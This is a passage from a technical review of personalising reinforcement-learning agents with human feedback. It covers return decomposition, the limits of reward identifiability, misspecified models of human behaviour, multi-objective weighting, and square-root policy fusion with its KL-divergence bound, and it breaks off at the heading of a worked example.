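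A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, reads the trajectory and predicts the final score at every step. The reward for a step is the change in that prediction:

r_t = g_t − g_(t−1), with g₀ = 0

Here is an ideal case, in which a five-step drive visits the wanted lane at steps 2 and 4:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the wanted lane | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
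| Predicted final score | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reward for the step | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rewards add up to the final score of 2 because the intermediate predictions cancel, as *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) also notes. If the predictions were 0, 0.8, 0.9, 1.7 and 1.8, the rewards would total only 1.8, and steps 3 and 5 would each receive an undeserved reward of 0.1. RUDDER adds the missing 0.2 as an extra reward at the end.

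Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policies stay the same even if the network splits the score badly, because the total for every trajectory stays the same. A bad split only makes those policies harder to find. The method assumes no discounting, because moving a discounted reward to an earlier step would change its value.

The network in the table counts only visits that have already happened. If steering at step 1 guarantees the visit at step 2, and steering at step 3 guarantees the one at step 4, a network that has learned this will predict 1, 1, 2, 2, 2. The rewards become 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, which also total 2. They go to the actions that brought the car into the lane, which is more useful to an agent choosing actions.

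#### Why the network needs a memory

A network without memory has to estimate the final score from scratch at each step, and any random change in its estimate becomes a false reward. Consecutive predictions by a recurrent network draw on the same memory, so their errors are usually similar and largely cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the other. Palattuparambil and colleagues use an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, with 64 units, and disable the mechanism that would let it forget.

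Memory doesn't help if the network can read the answer from the last state. If the car's dashboard displayed a running count of visits, the network could read the count at step 5, ignore the earlier steps and give step 5 all the credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away" and prevent it by feeding the network the differences between consecutive steps instead of the steps themselves. The motorway state contains the current lane but no count, so a network that reads the state directly still has to keep track of the visits.

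#### The loss and the training data

Palattuparambil and colleagues train their network with a main loss and one tenth of two auxiliary losses:

L = L_m + (L_c + L_e)/10

- **L_m** is the squared error of the last prediction, (l − g_T)², where l is the user's score and T is the last step.
- **L_c** is the average of (l − g_t)² over all steps, so it penalises the network for not predicting the final score earlier.
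- **L_e** comes from a second output, which forecasts what the network will predict three steps later. It is the average squared error of those forecasts.

In the five-step example, L_m is 0 because the last prediction is correct, and L_c is (4 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/5, or 1.2. Even with perfect forecasts (L_e = 0), the total loss is 0.12. If the visits could have been foreseen, other predictions would therefore have a lower loss than the "ideal" ones, and training will move credit towards the first sign of a coming visit. The weight of one tenth is a design choice; *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* gives its auxiliary loss a weight of 0.5.

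The network trains on the 2,000 scored trajectories. In Pong it receives only the 50-step snippets, because LSTMs handle very long sequences poorly. Arjona-Medina and colleagues likewise cut their Atari games into chunks of 500 frames. As a result, an action gets no credit for anything that happens after its snippet ends. This probably matters little when the wish concerns the position of a paddle, which can change within a few steps, but it would matter for a wish about how a game develops.

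Palattuparambil and colleagues run the network once for every action available in the current state and treat its predictions as Q-values, instead of training a new agent on the step rewards. The previous prediction is the same for every action, so subtracting it would not change their order. This method avoids new trials in the environment, but it relies on accurate predictions for actions that the stored trajectories may not contain. The proof that a bad split is harmless does not apply here, because it covers only an agent that trains on the rewards.

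RUDDER's own results give moderate support for the method. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added it to a standard algorithm and tested both versions on 52 Atari games. The modified algorithm learned faster on 32 games and finished with a higher score on 29. The gains were larger in games with long delays, which is encouraging because a score for a whole drive is also a delayed reward. But those scores came from the games themselves and contained no human error. *Align-RUDDER* (2020) replaces the LSTM with an alignment model that needs only a few demonstrations, which helps when good examples are scarce.

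### What the labels cannot reveal

Some facts about the hidden reward remain unknown however many labels the user gives. Suppose two segments each have H steps, and somebody adds a constant c to the reward for every step. Both returns increase by Hc, and their difference stays the same:

(G_A + Hc) − (G_B + Hc) = G_A − G_B

The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between two segments' total rewards. If the segments are the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step leaves this difference unchanged, so the labels fit both sets of rewards equally well. B-Pref compares only segments of equal length, so it cannot recover the constant. Christiano and colleagues shift the predicted rewards to an average of zero, which is a convention and is not learned from the user.

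The constant is harmless if every episode has the same length, but it can matter a great deal if an episode may end early. Suppose the reward is 1 for each step in the third lane and 0 elsewhere. A full 50-step drive with 11 steps in the third lane earns 11, and a car that crashes after three steps in the second lane earns 0. Subtracting 1 from every step changes these totals to −39 and −3, so crashing is now better. Adding 1 changes them to 61 and 3, which increases the advantage of staying on the road from 11 to 58. Comparisons between trajectories of equal length cannot distinguish these three rewards.

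Metcalf and colleagues mention a more extreme case, in which the reward is a constant penalty for each step. If an agent loses one point per step until it reaches its goal, every 50-step segment before the goal has a return of −50. An error-free simulated user would call every pair a tie, and the reward model would never learn that finishing sooner is better.

Scores for whole trajectories do not have this problem. Adding c to each step of a 50-step drive changes its total by 50c, so the total no longer matches the user's score. However, a single score does not determine how to divide the total between steps, as the two versions of the five-step example showed.

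#### Strong wishes and careful answers look alike

The scale of the reward is also ambiguous. In SimTeacher's formula without discounting, the chance of choosing A depends on β(G_A − G_B), so multiplying every reward by 10 and dividing β by 10 leaves that chance unchanged. One user might value each step in the third lane at 1 and answer carelessly, with β at 0.1, while another might value it at 0.1 and answer more carefully, with β at 1. Both users have a 73.1% chance of choosing a drive with 11 such steps over a drive with one. A learner that assumes β = 1 will estimate a reward of 0.1 per step for both users.

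Labels without errors put no limit on the size of the learned rewards. If the user always picks the segment with the higher return, the model can keep reducing its loss by making all its rewards larger. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues limit the rewards with a function whose output stays within fixed bounds. The learned rewards therefore have a different scale from the hidden ones, though the two rise and fall together reasonably well.

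*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for when such ambiguity matters. The ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that would produce the same data would also produce the same result in use. Ambiguity in the scale is therefore harmless for an agent that only maximises the learned reward, since multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change which policy is best. It is harmful for an agent that adds the user's reward to a task reward, because the scale then determines how much speed the agent gives up for the third lane.

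Their framework also covers potential shaping, which assigns each state a number Φ and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every step's reward. Without discounting, these additions sum to Φ(last state) − Φ(first state) over a segment, so comparisons between segments that share both endpoints cannot reveal the shaping. Potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment, so for an agent that maximises the reward, it makes no difference which version of the reward the learner finds.

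### What the stored trajectories leave out

A reward model cannot learn about behaviour that is missing from the recorded trajectories, even if every label is correct. This coverage problem is worst when the learner depends on trajectories saved from the original task, because that task may give the agent no incentive to do what the user wants.

The motorway is an easy case because the task policy already spends about 11 of every 50 steps in the third lane. In Pong, the finished task agent of Palattuparambil and colleagues spent 8% of its time in the region the user wanted, or about four steps in a 50-step snippet. In their navigation task, where an agent crosses a small map to reach a target, it entered the wanted region only 0.085 times per episode. At that rate, 2,000 episodes would contain about 170 visits, and more than 1,800 of them would contain none.

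The stored trajectories came from training, when the agent was still exploring, so they were probably more varied than the finished agent's behaviour. They evidently contained enough visits to the wanted region to learn from, because the intent policy on its own entered it about 6.5 times per episode. Without any visits, every trajectory would have scored 0, and the network could have learned only to predict 0 everywhere.

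Trajectories can also include the wanted behaviour in too few circumstances. If the task policy uses the third lane only when it is clear, the data cannot show whether the user likes the lane or likes clear roads. The personalised agent may then move into a third lane full of lorries, a situation for which the reward model has no labels.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes a related limit on comparisons. Even when the user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the fitted model is certain to recover their choice probabilities only for pairs that can appear in the data. Comparisons also have to link the alternatives, directly or indirectly, to put their scores on a common scale. If the user compares heavy-traffic drives only with each other, and light-traffic drives only with each other, adding a constant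 to every score in one group does not change the model's prediction for any of those comparisons. Learning is also more efficient when the alternatives differ greatly in value, because near-ties produce labels that are close to random.

Alternating between acting and asking the user for feedback improves coverage because the agent produces new behaviour for the user to judge. PEBBLE's exploration phase widens coverage before the first question. Both require more time in the environment, which Palattuparambil and colleagues set out to avoid. Metcalf and colleagues also use the unlabelled steps, training part of the reward model to predict what follows each action. This may help the model score actions with similar outcomes similarly, but it adds no information about the user's opinion of outcomes unlike any they have judged.

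### When the learner is wrong about the user

Every method so far assumes a rule connecting what people want to the feedback they give. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct rule leads to a nearly correct reward, using demonstrations instead of comparisons. Their learner assumes a model of how people act under each possible reward and picks the reward that makes the observed actions most probable.

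In any environment with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model can provably produce a large error in the learned reward. The squared error in the reward can exceed half the largest possible squared distance between two candidate rewards.

The proof uses a hypothetical person whose actions are numbers from 0 to 1. Suppose the person wants values near 0 and the learner sees a single action, 0.9. In a tiny interval around 0.9, the person's probability density is far higher than the assumed model predicts, but only when they want values near 0. The interval is so narrow that the person rarely acts within it, so the assumed model is still almost correct overall. But the learner concludes from the action that the person wants values near 1. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice because it requires errors at exactly the actions the learner happens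 to see.

Their second answer is more hopeful. If both the real behaviour and the assumed model vary smoothly enough with the reward's parameters, a condition called strong log-concavity, then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between model and person

The divergence measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ, and halving it halves the limit on the error. The value of c measures how strongly the condition holds. Roughly, the condition requires that if an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it does not become attractive again as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates the condition.

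They also limit the divergence for particular biases. For a short-sighted person whose discount factor is γ* when the learner assumes γ̃, it is at most

2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)]

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. With five actions, a largest reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, this comes to 900. For comparison, no policy over five actions can have a divergence of more than about 1.6 from random choice. The formula shows that a better estimate of the person's foresight improves the guarantee, but it says almost nothing about how accurate the reward will be.

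Experimental results are more encouraging. Hong and colleagues simulated short-sighted people, people with false beliefs about the environment and people still learning the task, and found no case in which a small error in the model of human behaviour produced a disastrous reward. They then collected trajectories from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, and trained a policy to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity. As the learner's model of human behaviour moved from near-perfect play towards this human policy, the error in the learned reward fell.

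That experiment had only one unknown, the position of the landing pad, and it pooled all ten players into one policy. It suggests that a better model of people in general helps to infer a simple goal. Personalisation requires inferring the wishes of one player, and the experiment did not test whether a model of the average player is good enough for that.

#### A less optimistic view

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic about learning from demonstrations. They calculate exactly how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the reward exceeds a chosen limit, and find that very mild departures can cause very large errors.

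The disagreement with Hong and colleagues is partly about how to measure error. They use the distance between reward parameters, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises because similar parameters can describe very different rewards. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the third lane are close together but represent opposite preferences. Rewards of 0.01 and 100 are far apart but lead to the same best policy if there is no other reward. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that better measures exist. They also assume that enough data would identify a unique reward, so their guarantee does not cover the ambiguities described above.

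Some assumptions about how people behave are safer than others. Kaufmann and colleagues report earlier work by Skalse and Abate showing that a learner that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates no misspecification, while one that assumes Boltzmann behaviour tolerates quite a range. They also describe a study of people who either simply do the task or deliberately teach it. A learner always does worse when it mistakes someone doing the task for a teacher than when it mistakes a teacher for someone doing the task.

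Boltzmann behaviour is still a risky default assumption. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann behaviour did much more damage than the irrational behaviour itself. One simulated person could see only four steps ahead, so they walked to a nearby reward and missed a better one that was further away. The learner that assumed Boltzmann behaviour inferred that the nearby reward was almost as good, a mistake it would have avoided if it had accounted for the person's short sight.

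#### Wrong assumptions about comparisons

A reward model can sometimes learn the correct ranking from biased comparisons. The user from the previous section discounts earlier rewards by a factor of 0.8 per step and so prefers (0, 0, 2) to (3, 0, 0). If one event is worth 3, another is worth 2, and each can occur at any of three positions in its clip, this user picks the wrong event in only one of the nine combinations, when the better event comes first and the other comes last. The reward model will therefore still rank the events correctly if clips start at random moments, but it will learn the wrong order if the better event always comes first and the other last, as overtaking might come before settling into a lane.

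Other choices do not fit any reward. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry formula can describe a user exactly only if each alternative can be assigned a positive number h such that the odds of choosing A over B are always h_A/h_B. A user might prefer drive A to B for its speed, B to C for its lane and C to A for its smoothness, each time with odds of 9 to 1. Under this formula, the first two preferences imply odds of 81 to 1 for A over C, but this user's odds are 1 to 9.

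Pukdee and colleagues prove that in such cases the learner finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, with each pair weighted by how often the user compared it. If this user compares the three pairs equally often, all three drives get the same score. If they compare A with B eight times as often as either of the other pairs, the model ranks A first, C second and B last. It gives A a 69% chance of being preferred to C, although the user would pick C nine times out of ten. The choice of questions therefore affects which reward the model learns, and collecting more labels in the same proportions will not remove this effect.

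The learned reward can even reverse the preference it was fitted to. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a paper about language models that flatter their users, constructs four responses in two groups. By the paper's measure, the true choices favour the first group, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward gives that group the lower average. Errors about the environment can also distort the reward. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) shows that when the learner has to estimate parts of the state it cannot see, mistakes in those estimates add a separate term to the reward error, beyond the error from having too few labels.

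One remedy is to learn how people behave instead of assuming it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes methods that observe people in tasks where the reward is known. In a driving task, for example, researchers know that nobody wants to hit an obstacle, and can use this to estimate a person's skill. For a personalised agent, this would mean asking each user to complete some tasks with known goals before the agent tries to infer the user's unknown goals.

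The researcher knows the rule a scripted teacher follows and may build it into the learner. SimTeacher's noisy-choice version, with β = 1 and no other faults, chooses between segments by exactly the formula that Christiano and colleagues fit. Its answers are noisy, but the learner's only wrong assumption about the user is its allowance for random answers. SimTeacher's recency version also violates the learner's assumption that every step in a segment has equal weight.

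## How feedback signals are combined with each other and with the task

When a user likes the third lane and dislikes the first, the learner has to combine these two preferences, then balance the result against speed and safety. Mixed feedback combines the preferences by adding their scores. A drive with 20 steps in the third lane and 5 in the first scores 15, the same as a drive with 15 steps in the third lane and none in the first.

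In the sum, one wanted step therefore makes up for one unwanted step, a rate the user never chose. A driver who hates the first lane might need three wanted steps to make up for each unwanted one. For that driver, the drive with 20 wanted steps scores only 5, while the other still scores 15. A reward model fitted to the sums learns the one-for-one rate, because every score in its training data follows that rate.

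The rate also depends on how readily people praise and criticise. If a user reports every unwanted step but only half of the wanted ones, the two drives score 5 and 7.5, even though the user's wishes have not changed.

### Letting the user decline to choose

One way to avoid a fixed rate is to let people say that two drives are good in different ways. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), Drago, Mussi and colleagues let the user label a pair of trajectories in one of four ways: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Earlier methods usually discard incomparable pairs, even though these pairs show where the user's aims conflict.

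Their model gives each trajectory a separate value for each of d aims. If δ lists the differences between the two trajectories, each label has a score:

- **First better:** (δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2
- **Second better:** −(δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2
- **Equally good:** a
- **Incomparable:** b + c√d × (standard deviation of δ)

The probability of a label is proportional to the exponential of its score. The constants a and b set how readily the user gives the last two labels, and c sets how sensitive the user is to conflict.

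The two drives above differ by +5 on wanted steps and −5 on avoiding unwanted ones. With a = 1, b = 0 and c = ½, the model predicts "incomparable" with 88% probability, whereas the drives would tie under mixed feedback. If the first drive had five more wanted steps and the same number of unwanted ones, the most likely label would be "first better", at 58%.

This model is harder to fit than an ordinary reward model. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more aims, no model that uses the four labels sensibly can have a convex loss, meaning one where any minimum is the best possible. Training can therefore settle on a poor solution. The designer also has to know how many aims there are, and the model learns a separate reward for each, so somebody still has to choose between them.

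### Treating all feedback as evidence about one reward

A user may compare clips, rate drives and stop the agent. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat every signal as evidence about a single hidden reward. This avoids adding the signals together, which makes little sense because nobody knows how many rating points a stop is worth.

They interpret each piece of feedback as a choice. The learner needs to know which options the user had, and needs a *grounding function*, ψ, that translates each option into behaviour. In a pairwise comparison, the options are simply the two clips. A user who switches a robot off could also have left it running, so the options are for the robot to stay where it is or to carry on. If each choice depends only on the reward and some random noise, the probability of all n choices together is the product of their separate probabilities:

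P(c₁, …, c_n | r) = ∏ᵢ exp[βᵢ r(ψᵢ(cᵢ))] / Σ_c exp[βᵢ r(ψᵢ(c))]

The sum in the denominator covers the options available for that piece of feedback. Each kind of feedback has its own β, so careful answers can count for more than careless ones.

Suppose a robot's user either minds it crossing a rug, which carries a penalty of 1, or does not care, and both are equally likely at first. The user prefers a clip in which the robot goes round the rug. With β = 1, this choice has a probability of 73.1% if the user minds and 50% if not, which raises the probability that the user minds to 59%. Later the user switches the robot off just before it reaches the rug. With β = 2 for this kind of feedback, and no penalty for standing still, the probability of switching it off is 88.1% if the user minds and 50% if not. Multiplying the probabilities of the two pieces of feedback gives 0.644 if the user minds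 and 0.25 if not, so the learner is now 72% sure that the user minds.

Metz and colleagues describe six kinds of feedback in the same formal terms. Baur and colleagues build their reward model on the same product. They argue that it removes the need to weight each kind of feedback by hand, or to train separate reward models and then reconcile their scales. However, the β values act much like weights. If the learner overestimates how carefully people press the off switch, a few accidental presses can outweigh many considered comparisons.

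The product also assumes that each piece of feedback is independent of the others once the reward is known. If a user annoyed by a near miss stops the car and then gives the whole drive a low rating, the learner counts the same annoyance twice.

#### Praise, blame and the choice of signal

Jeon and colleagues' approach also interprets positive and negative scores relative to what the user expected, because people tend to praise or punish an agent on that basis. It treats feedback as a choice between what the robot did and what the user expected it to do. Praise selects the first and punishment the second. If a driver expects 25 steps in the third lane and gets 20, a punishment means that 25 would have been better. A learner that treats the punishment as a reward of −1 could infer that the driver dislikes the lane.

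The kind of feedback a person chooses can itself be informative. Switching a robot off instead of correcting it suggests that a correction would not have been enough. The learner can also choose which kind to ask for. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were the most informative at the start, when the learner knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better for refining its estimate later.

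The same framework can treat the designer's task reward as further evidence, since designers choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. This works if the designer and the user want the same thing, but in personalisation they often don't, and multiplying the likelihoods would treat a real difference between them as noise. Jeon and colleagues also warn that adapting to users takes control away from designers, who may need to impose fixed constraints on systems such as self-driving cars. The joint likelihood can therefore be used to learn what one user wants, but balancing that against the task needs a separate rule.

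### Adding the user's signal to the task reward

According to Bignold and colleagues, advice can enter a learning agent through its reward, its policy or the way it makes decisions. The most direct method is to add the user's signal to the task reward while the agent learns.

The size of the feedback signal determines whether the agent still does its task. Suppose an agent has 20 steps to reach a target, which earns 1 point and ends the episode, and the user gives 1 point for every step in a favourite region. If the agent reaches the region after five steps and stays there, it earns 15 points. If it spends two steps there and goes on to the target, it earns only 3, so it will learn to stay in the region. If the user gives 0.05 points per step instead, staying earns 0.75 and going on to the target earns 1.1, so the agent will learn to complete the task.

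Potential shaping would avoid this problem because it preserves the policies that are best for the task, but it therefore cannot make an agent personalise its behaviour at the expense of the task. It is useful for advice that helps an agent learn faster, but a user who wants to give up some speed for the third lane has to change which policy is best.

### Weighing two rewards

Multi-objective learning keeps the task reward and the user's reward separate until somebody chooses their weights. The usual rule is a weighted sum:

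r = w r_task + (1 − w) r_user

*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that this turns the problem into an equivalent single-reward problem that ordinary learning algorithms can solve. For any fixed w, the method is therefore the same as adding a scaled signal to the task reward, but keeping the rewards separate allows w to change later. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes the alternatives in single-objective learning as leaving some aims out or adding them into one number.

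Palattuparambil and colleagues use a weighted sum as a baseline for their own method. They scale the user's learned reward to between −1 and 1, replace the rewards in the stored trajectories with the equally weighted sum, and train a new agent on these trajectories. This needs no new trials in the environment, but the training must be repeated for each user.

They also tried weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on the motorway, and the car spent 9.6, 11.6 and 23.7 steps in the third lane, where the user wanted it. Their formula attaches the weight to the task reward, but these figures presumably refer to the weight on the user's reward, since time in the wanted lane rises with it. The first increase in weight added about two steps and the second about twelve, so a user who wanted 18 steps would have had to try several weights to find the right one.

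#### Compromises that no weight can select

Some good compromises are out of reach whatever the weight. Imagine three policies with the following returns:

| Policy | Task return | User's return |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the user | 10 | 0 |
| Ignore the task | 0 | 10 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 |

Each of the three is better than each of the others on one measure, so all three are *Pareto optimal*. The compromise has a weighted sum of 4 for every w. The better of the other two always has a sum of at least 5, so maximising the weighted sum never selects the compromise. If the compromise earned 6 on each measure, it would have the highest sum for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

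*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), a paper on training language models, explains geometrically why fixed reward weights cannot reach some policies. If each policy is a point on a graph of its scores on two objectives, optimising with fixed weights is like sliding a straight line inwards until it touches the first point. The line can never touch a point that lies in a dent between two others. The paper therefore varies the weights during training.

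Whether this matters depends on whether the user judges each drive or the average over many drives. An agent that tossed a coin before each drive to decide whether to ignore the user or the task for that drive would average 5 on both measures, which is better than 4. But a driver might prefer a moderate result every time to a mix of drives that ignore them and drives that get nowhere. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* notes that the best policy can differ considerably between the two cases.

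Weights cannot express strict priorities either. If the penalty for a crash is 10 and the reward for each step in the third lane is 0.3, 40 extra steps in that lane outweigh a crash. A designer can raise the penalty, but how large it must be depends on how long a drive can last.

#### Policies that take the weights as an input

A *preference-conditioned* policy takes the weights as input along with the state, so a user can adjust the weights without retraining the agent. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) uses such a policy for lorries, with weights on safety, time and energy.

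However, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* that the agent may disregard the weights. The most common measure of success, hypervolume, records how much of the space of possible results an agent's set of results covers, but not which weights led to which result. An agent that drove fast when asked to favour the lane, and vice versa, would produce the same set of results, and therefore the same hypervolume, as one that followed the weights.

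De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose using a rank correlation to check whether the return for each aim rises with its weight. The obedient agent would score +1 and the contrary one −1. For personalisation, this check matters at least as much as the range of results, since the user needs the right result for their own weights.

### Fusing two policies

Policy fusion combines the action probabilities of two policies after training, without changing the rewards. Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov proposed it in *Policy Fusion for Adaptive and Customizable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) for video games, where designers often want to change a character's style or teach it to use a new object. They train a small policy for the new behaviour and fuse it with the character's main policy. In their dungeon game, training the main policy took about 66 hours and an additional one about six. Several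 characters can also share one additional policy.

Palattuparambil and colleagues fuse the task policy with the intent policy, which they infer from the user's scores. They have Q-values for both, from the driving network and from the recurrent network that predicts the user's score, and convert each set into a Boltzmann policy:

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)/T)

This is the formula that the simulated demonstrators follow, with 1/T in place of β. A low temperature T makes the policy strongly favour its best action, and a high T makes the probabilities more even. No action has a probability of exactly zero, so the two policies always have some actions in common.

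For example, an agent might choose between two actions, A and B, with task Q-values of 1.0 and 0.6. At a task temperature of 0.4, the task policy chooses A with probability 73.1%. The user prefers B, and the intent Q-values are 0 for A and 2 for B. At an intent temperature of 1, the intent policy chooses A with probability 11.9%.

#### Average, product and square root

The fused policy could be the average of the two policies, their product, or the square root of their product. The last two need dividing by a constant so that the probabilities add up to 1. The table gives the fused probability of A for three intent policies, with the task policy's probability of A fixed at 73.1%.

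| Intent policy's probability of A | Average | Product | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.9% (opposed to the task) | 42.5% | 26.9% | 37.8% |
| 73.1% (identical to the task) | 73.1% | 88.1% | 73.1% |
| 50% (indifferent) | 61.6% | 73.1% | 62.2% |

Palattuparambil and colleagues choose the square root because it meets two requirements. First, fusing identical policies should change nothing. This rules out the product, which they prove leaves the task policy unchanged only if the intent policy is completely random. Second, the fused policy should favour actions that both policies support, which rules out the average.

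With three or more actions, averaging the task policy and the intent policy can make an action that is acceptable under both the least likely. Suppose the task policy gives three actions probabilities of 69%, 30% and 1%, and the intent policy gives them 1%, 30% and 69%. The average is 35%, 30% and 35%, so the middle action is the least likely. After normalising, the product gives the middle action 87%, and the square root of the product gives it 64%.

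The last row of the table favours the product. When a user has no opinion about the choice between A and B, the agent should follow the task policy, and with the product it does so exactly. The square root makes the agent more random, lowering the probability of A from 73.1% to 62.2%, although it behaves well when the user agrees with the task.

Sestini and colleagues also tested rules that depend on the *entropy* of a policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities. Their most successful rule gives the additional policy more weight when its entropy is low:

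π_fused = H π_main + (1 − H) π_additional

Here H is the additional policy's entropy, which must lie between 0 and 1 for the weights to make sense. In a simulated room where one policy collected red boxes and the other green balls, the rule did as well as agents trained or retrained on the sum of both rewards, and the product came second among the fusion rules. In some dungeon experiments the rule even beat retraining, which Sestini and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of adding a hand-written reward to a learned one with a different scale. Low entropy is a questionable guide for personalisation, though, because a user's policy can strongly favour one action when the choice hardly matters to the user but is critical for safety.

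#### How far fusion can move the agent from its task

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

KL(π₁, π₂) = Σ_a π₁(a) log[π₁(a)/π₂(a)]

It is 0 if the two are identical and has no upper limit. For the square-root rule, the fused policy is

π_fused(a) = √[π_task(a) π_intent(a)] / Z, where Z = Σ_a √[π_task(a) π_intent(a)]

Substituting this into the divergence gives

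KL(task, fused) = Σ_a π_task(a) log{Z π_task(a) / √[π_task(a) π_intent(a)]}

The constant Z comes out of the sum as log Z, because the task probabilities add up to 1. What remains inside the logarithm is the square root of π_task(a)/π_intent(a), and a square root becomes a factor of one half outside the logarithm. Therefore

KL(task, fused) = log Z + ½ KL(task, intent)

Z equals 1 if the policies are identical and is smaller otherwise, so log Z is never positive. The divergence between the task policy and the fused policy is therefore at most half of that between the task policy and the intent policy. In the example with A and B, KL(task, intent) is 1.007 and Z is 0.782, so the divergence between the task policy and the fused policy is −0.246 + 0.503, or 0.257.

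Palattuparambil and colleagues then replace KL(task, intent) with a bound based on the gap between the temperatures and the largest gap between the Q-values. For the same example, this bound is about 0.86, which is correct but looser than the 0.503 that follows directly from the derivation.

The bound offers only modest reassurance. It is small only when the user and the task already agree, and it grows without limit as they diverge. It also applies to the probabilities at a single step, but one unusual action at the wrong moment can cause a crash.

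The agent in the experiments always takes the most probable action under the fused policy instead of sampling from it. Taking a square root does not change which action is most probable, so the agent acts the same way with the square root as with the plain product, and the experiments cannot show that either is better. The bound also does not cover this agent. With two actions, if fusion lowers the probability of one from 51% to 49%, the divergence is tiny, but the agent switches from always taking that action to never taking it.

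#### When good policies combine badly

The square-root rule is closely related to an earlier method. Multiplying Boltzmann policies adds the exponents, so the fused policy is proportional to

exp{½ [Q_task(a)/T_task + Q_intent(a)/T_intent]}

With equal temperatures, this is a Boltzmann policy for the average of the two Q-values. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) combined robot skills by averaging their Q-values. They trained a robot arm to stack Lego blocks and, separately, to avoid an obstacle. With the obstacle in place, the stacking policy hit it every time and succeeded in three of ten attempts, while the avoidance policy never stacked the blocks. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten attempts.

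Averaging Q-values can overestimate what the agent can achieve, however, because each Q-value assumes that the agent will follow its own policy afterwards, and the agent cannot follow two conflicting policies at once. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that the average never underestimates what the agent can achieve on the combined reward, and that the overestimate is limited by how much the policies will disagree in future states. Each future step adds a discounted −log Z to this limit, where Z is the sum of square roots above. The proof assumes that each policy is the best one for its own reward plus a bonus for randomness, but Palattuparambil and colleagues did not obtain their Q-values from such policies.

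In *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018) constructed cases in a 64-square grid to show when averaging two policies' Q-values fails. Averaging worked well when one policy headed left and the other up, because the agent could do both. When one headed left and the other right, the combined agent failed to commit to a direction.

In Hunt and colleagues' "tricky" case, two policies were combined with equal weights. One corner contained a reward of 1 for each policy, but in different squares, so the combined agent could earn only 0.5 per step there. In the opposite corner, it could earn 0.75 per step from squares that rewarded both policies. Both policies led towards the first corner, so the combined agent went there, and the conflict appeared only after it arrived. Hunt and colleagues correct for this by learning how much the policies will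 differ later and subtracting that from the average. In principle, this recovers the best policy for the combined reward, but it requires further learning for each pair of policies. Without the correction, fusion is most reliable when a user's wish concerns details that the task leaves open.

### Changing the balance during an episode

Even if the policies rarely conflict, a fixed balance between them cannot represent a preference that should stop applying once the agent has satisfied it. Palattuparambil and colleagues give the example of an agent that should visit a checkpoint on the way to its target. The intent policy favours the checkpoint as much after the visit as before it, so the fused agent may keep returning there and never reach the target.

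Their solution, dynamic fusion, raises the intent policy's temperature once the agent has done enough of what the user wants. At a high temperature, the intent policy is almost random and the task policy decides. At each step, the method takes the user's predicted reward for every available action, subtracts the average, and adds the result for the chosen action to a running total, g:

r′(a) = r(a) − average of r over all actions

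g = sum of r′ for the actions taken so far

T_intent = max{T_min, T_max / [1 + exp(−(g − η))]}

The threshold η sets how much reward has to accumulate before the temperature passes half of its maximum.

The rewards r come from return decomposition. Subtracting the average cancels the network's previous prediction, so the shifted reward is an action's intent Q-value minus the average.

The shift is necessary for avoidance feedback because the rewards are negative or zero, so an unshifted total could never rise. If one of five actions leads into an unwanted lane and has a reward of −1, and the others have a reward of 0, the average is −0.2. Subtracting this average gives −0.8 for entering the lane and +0.2 for staying out of it.

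#### A worked case

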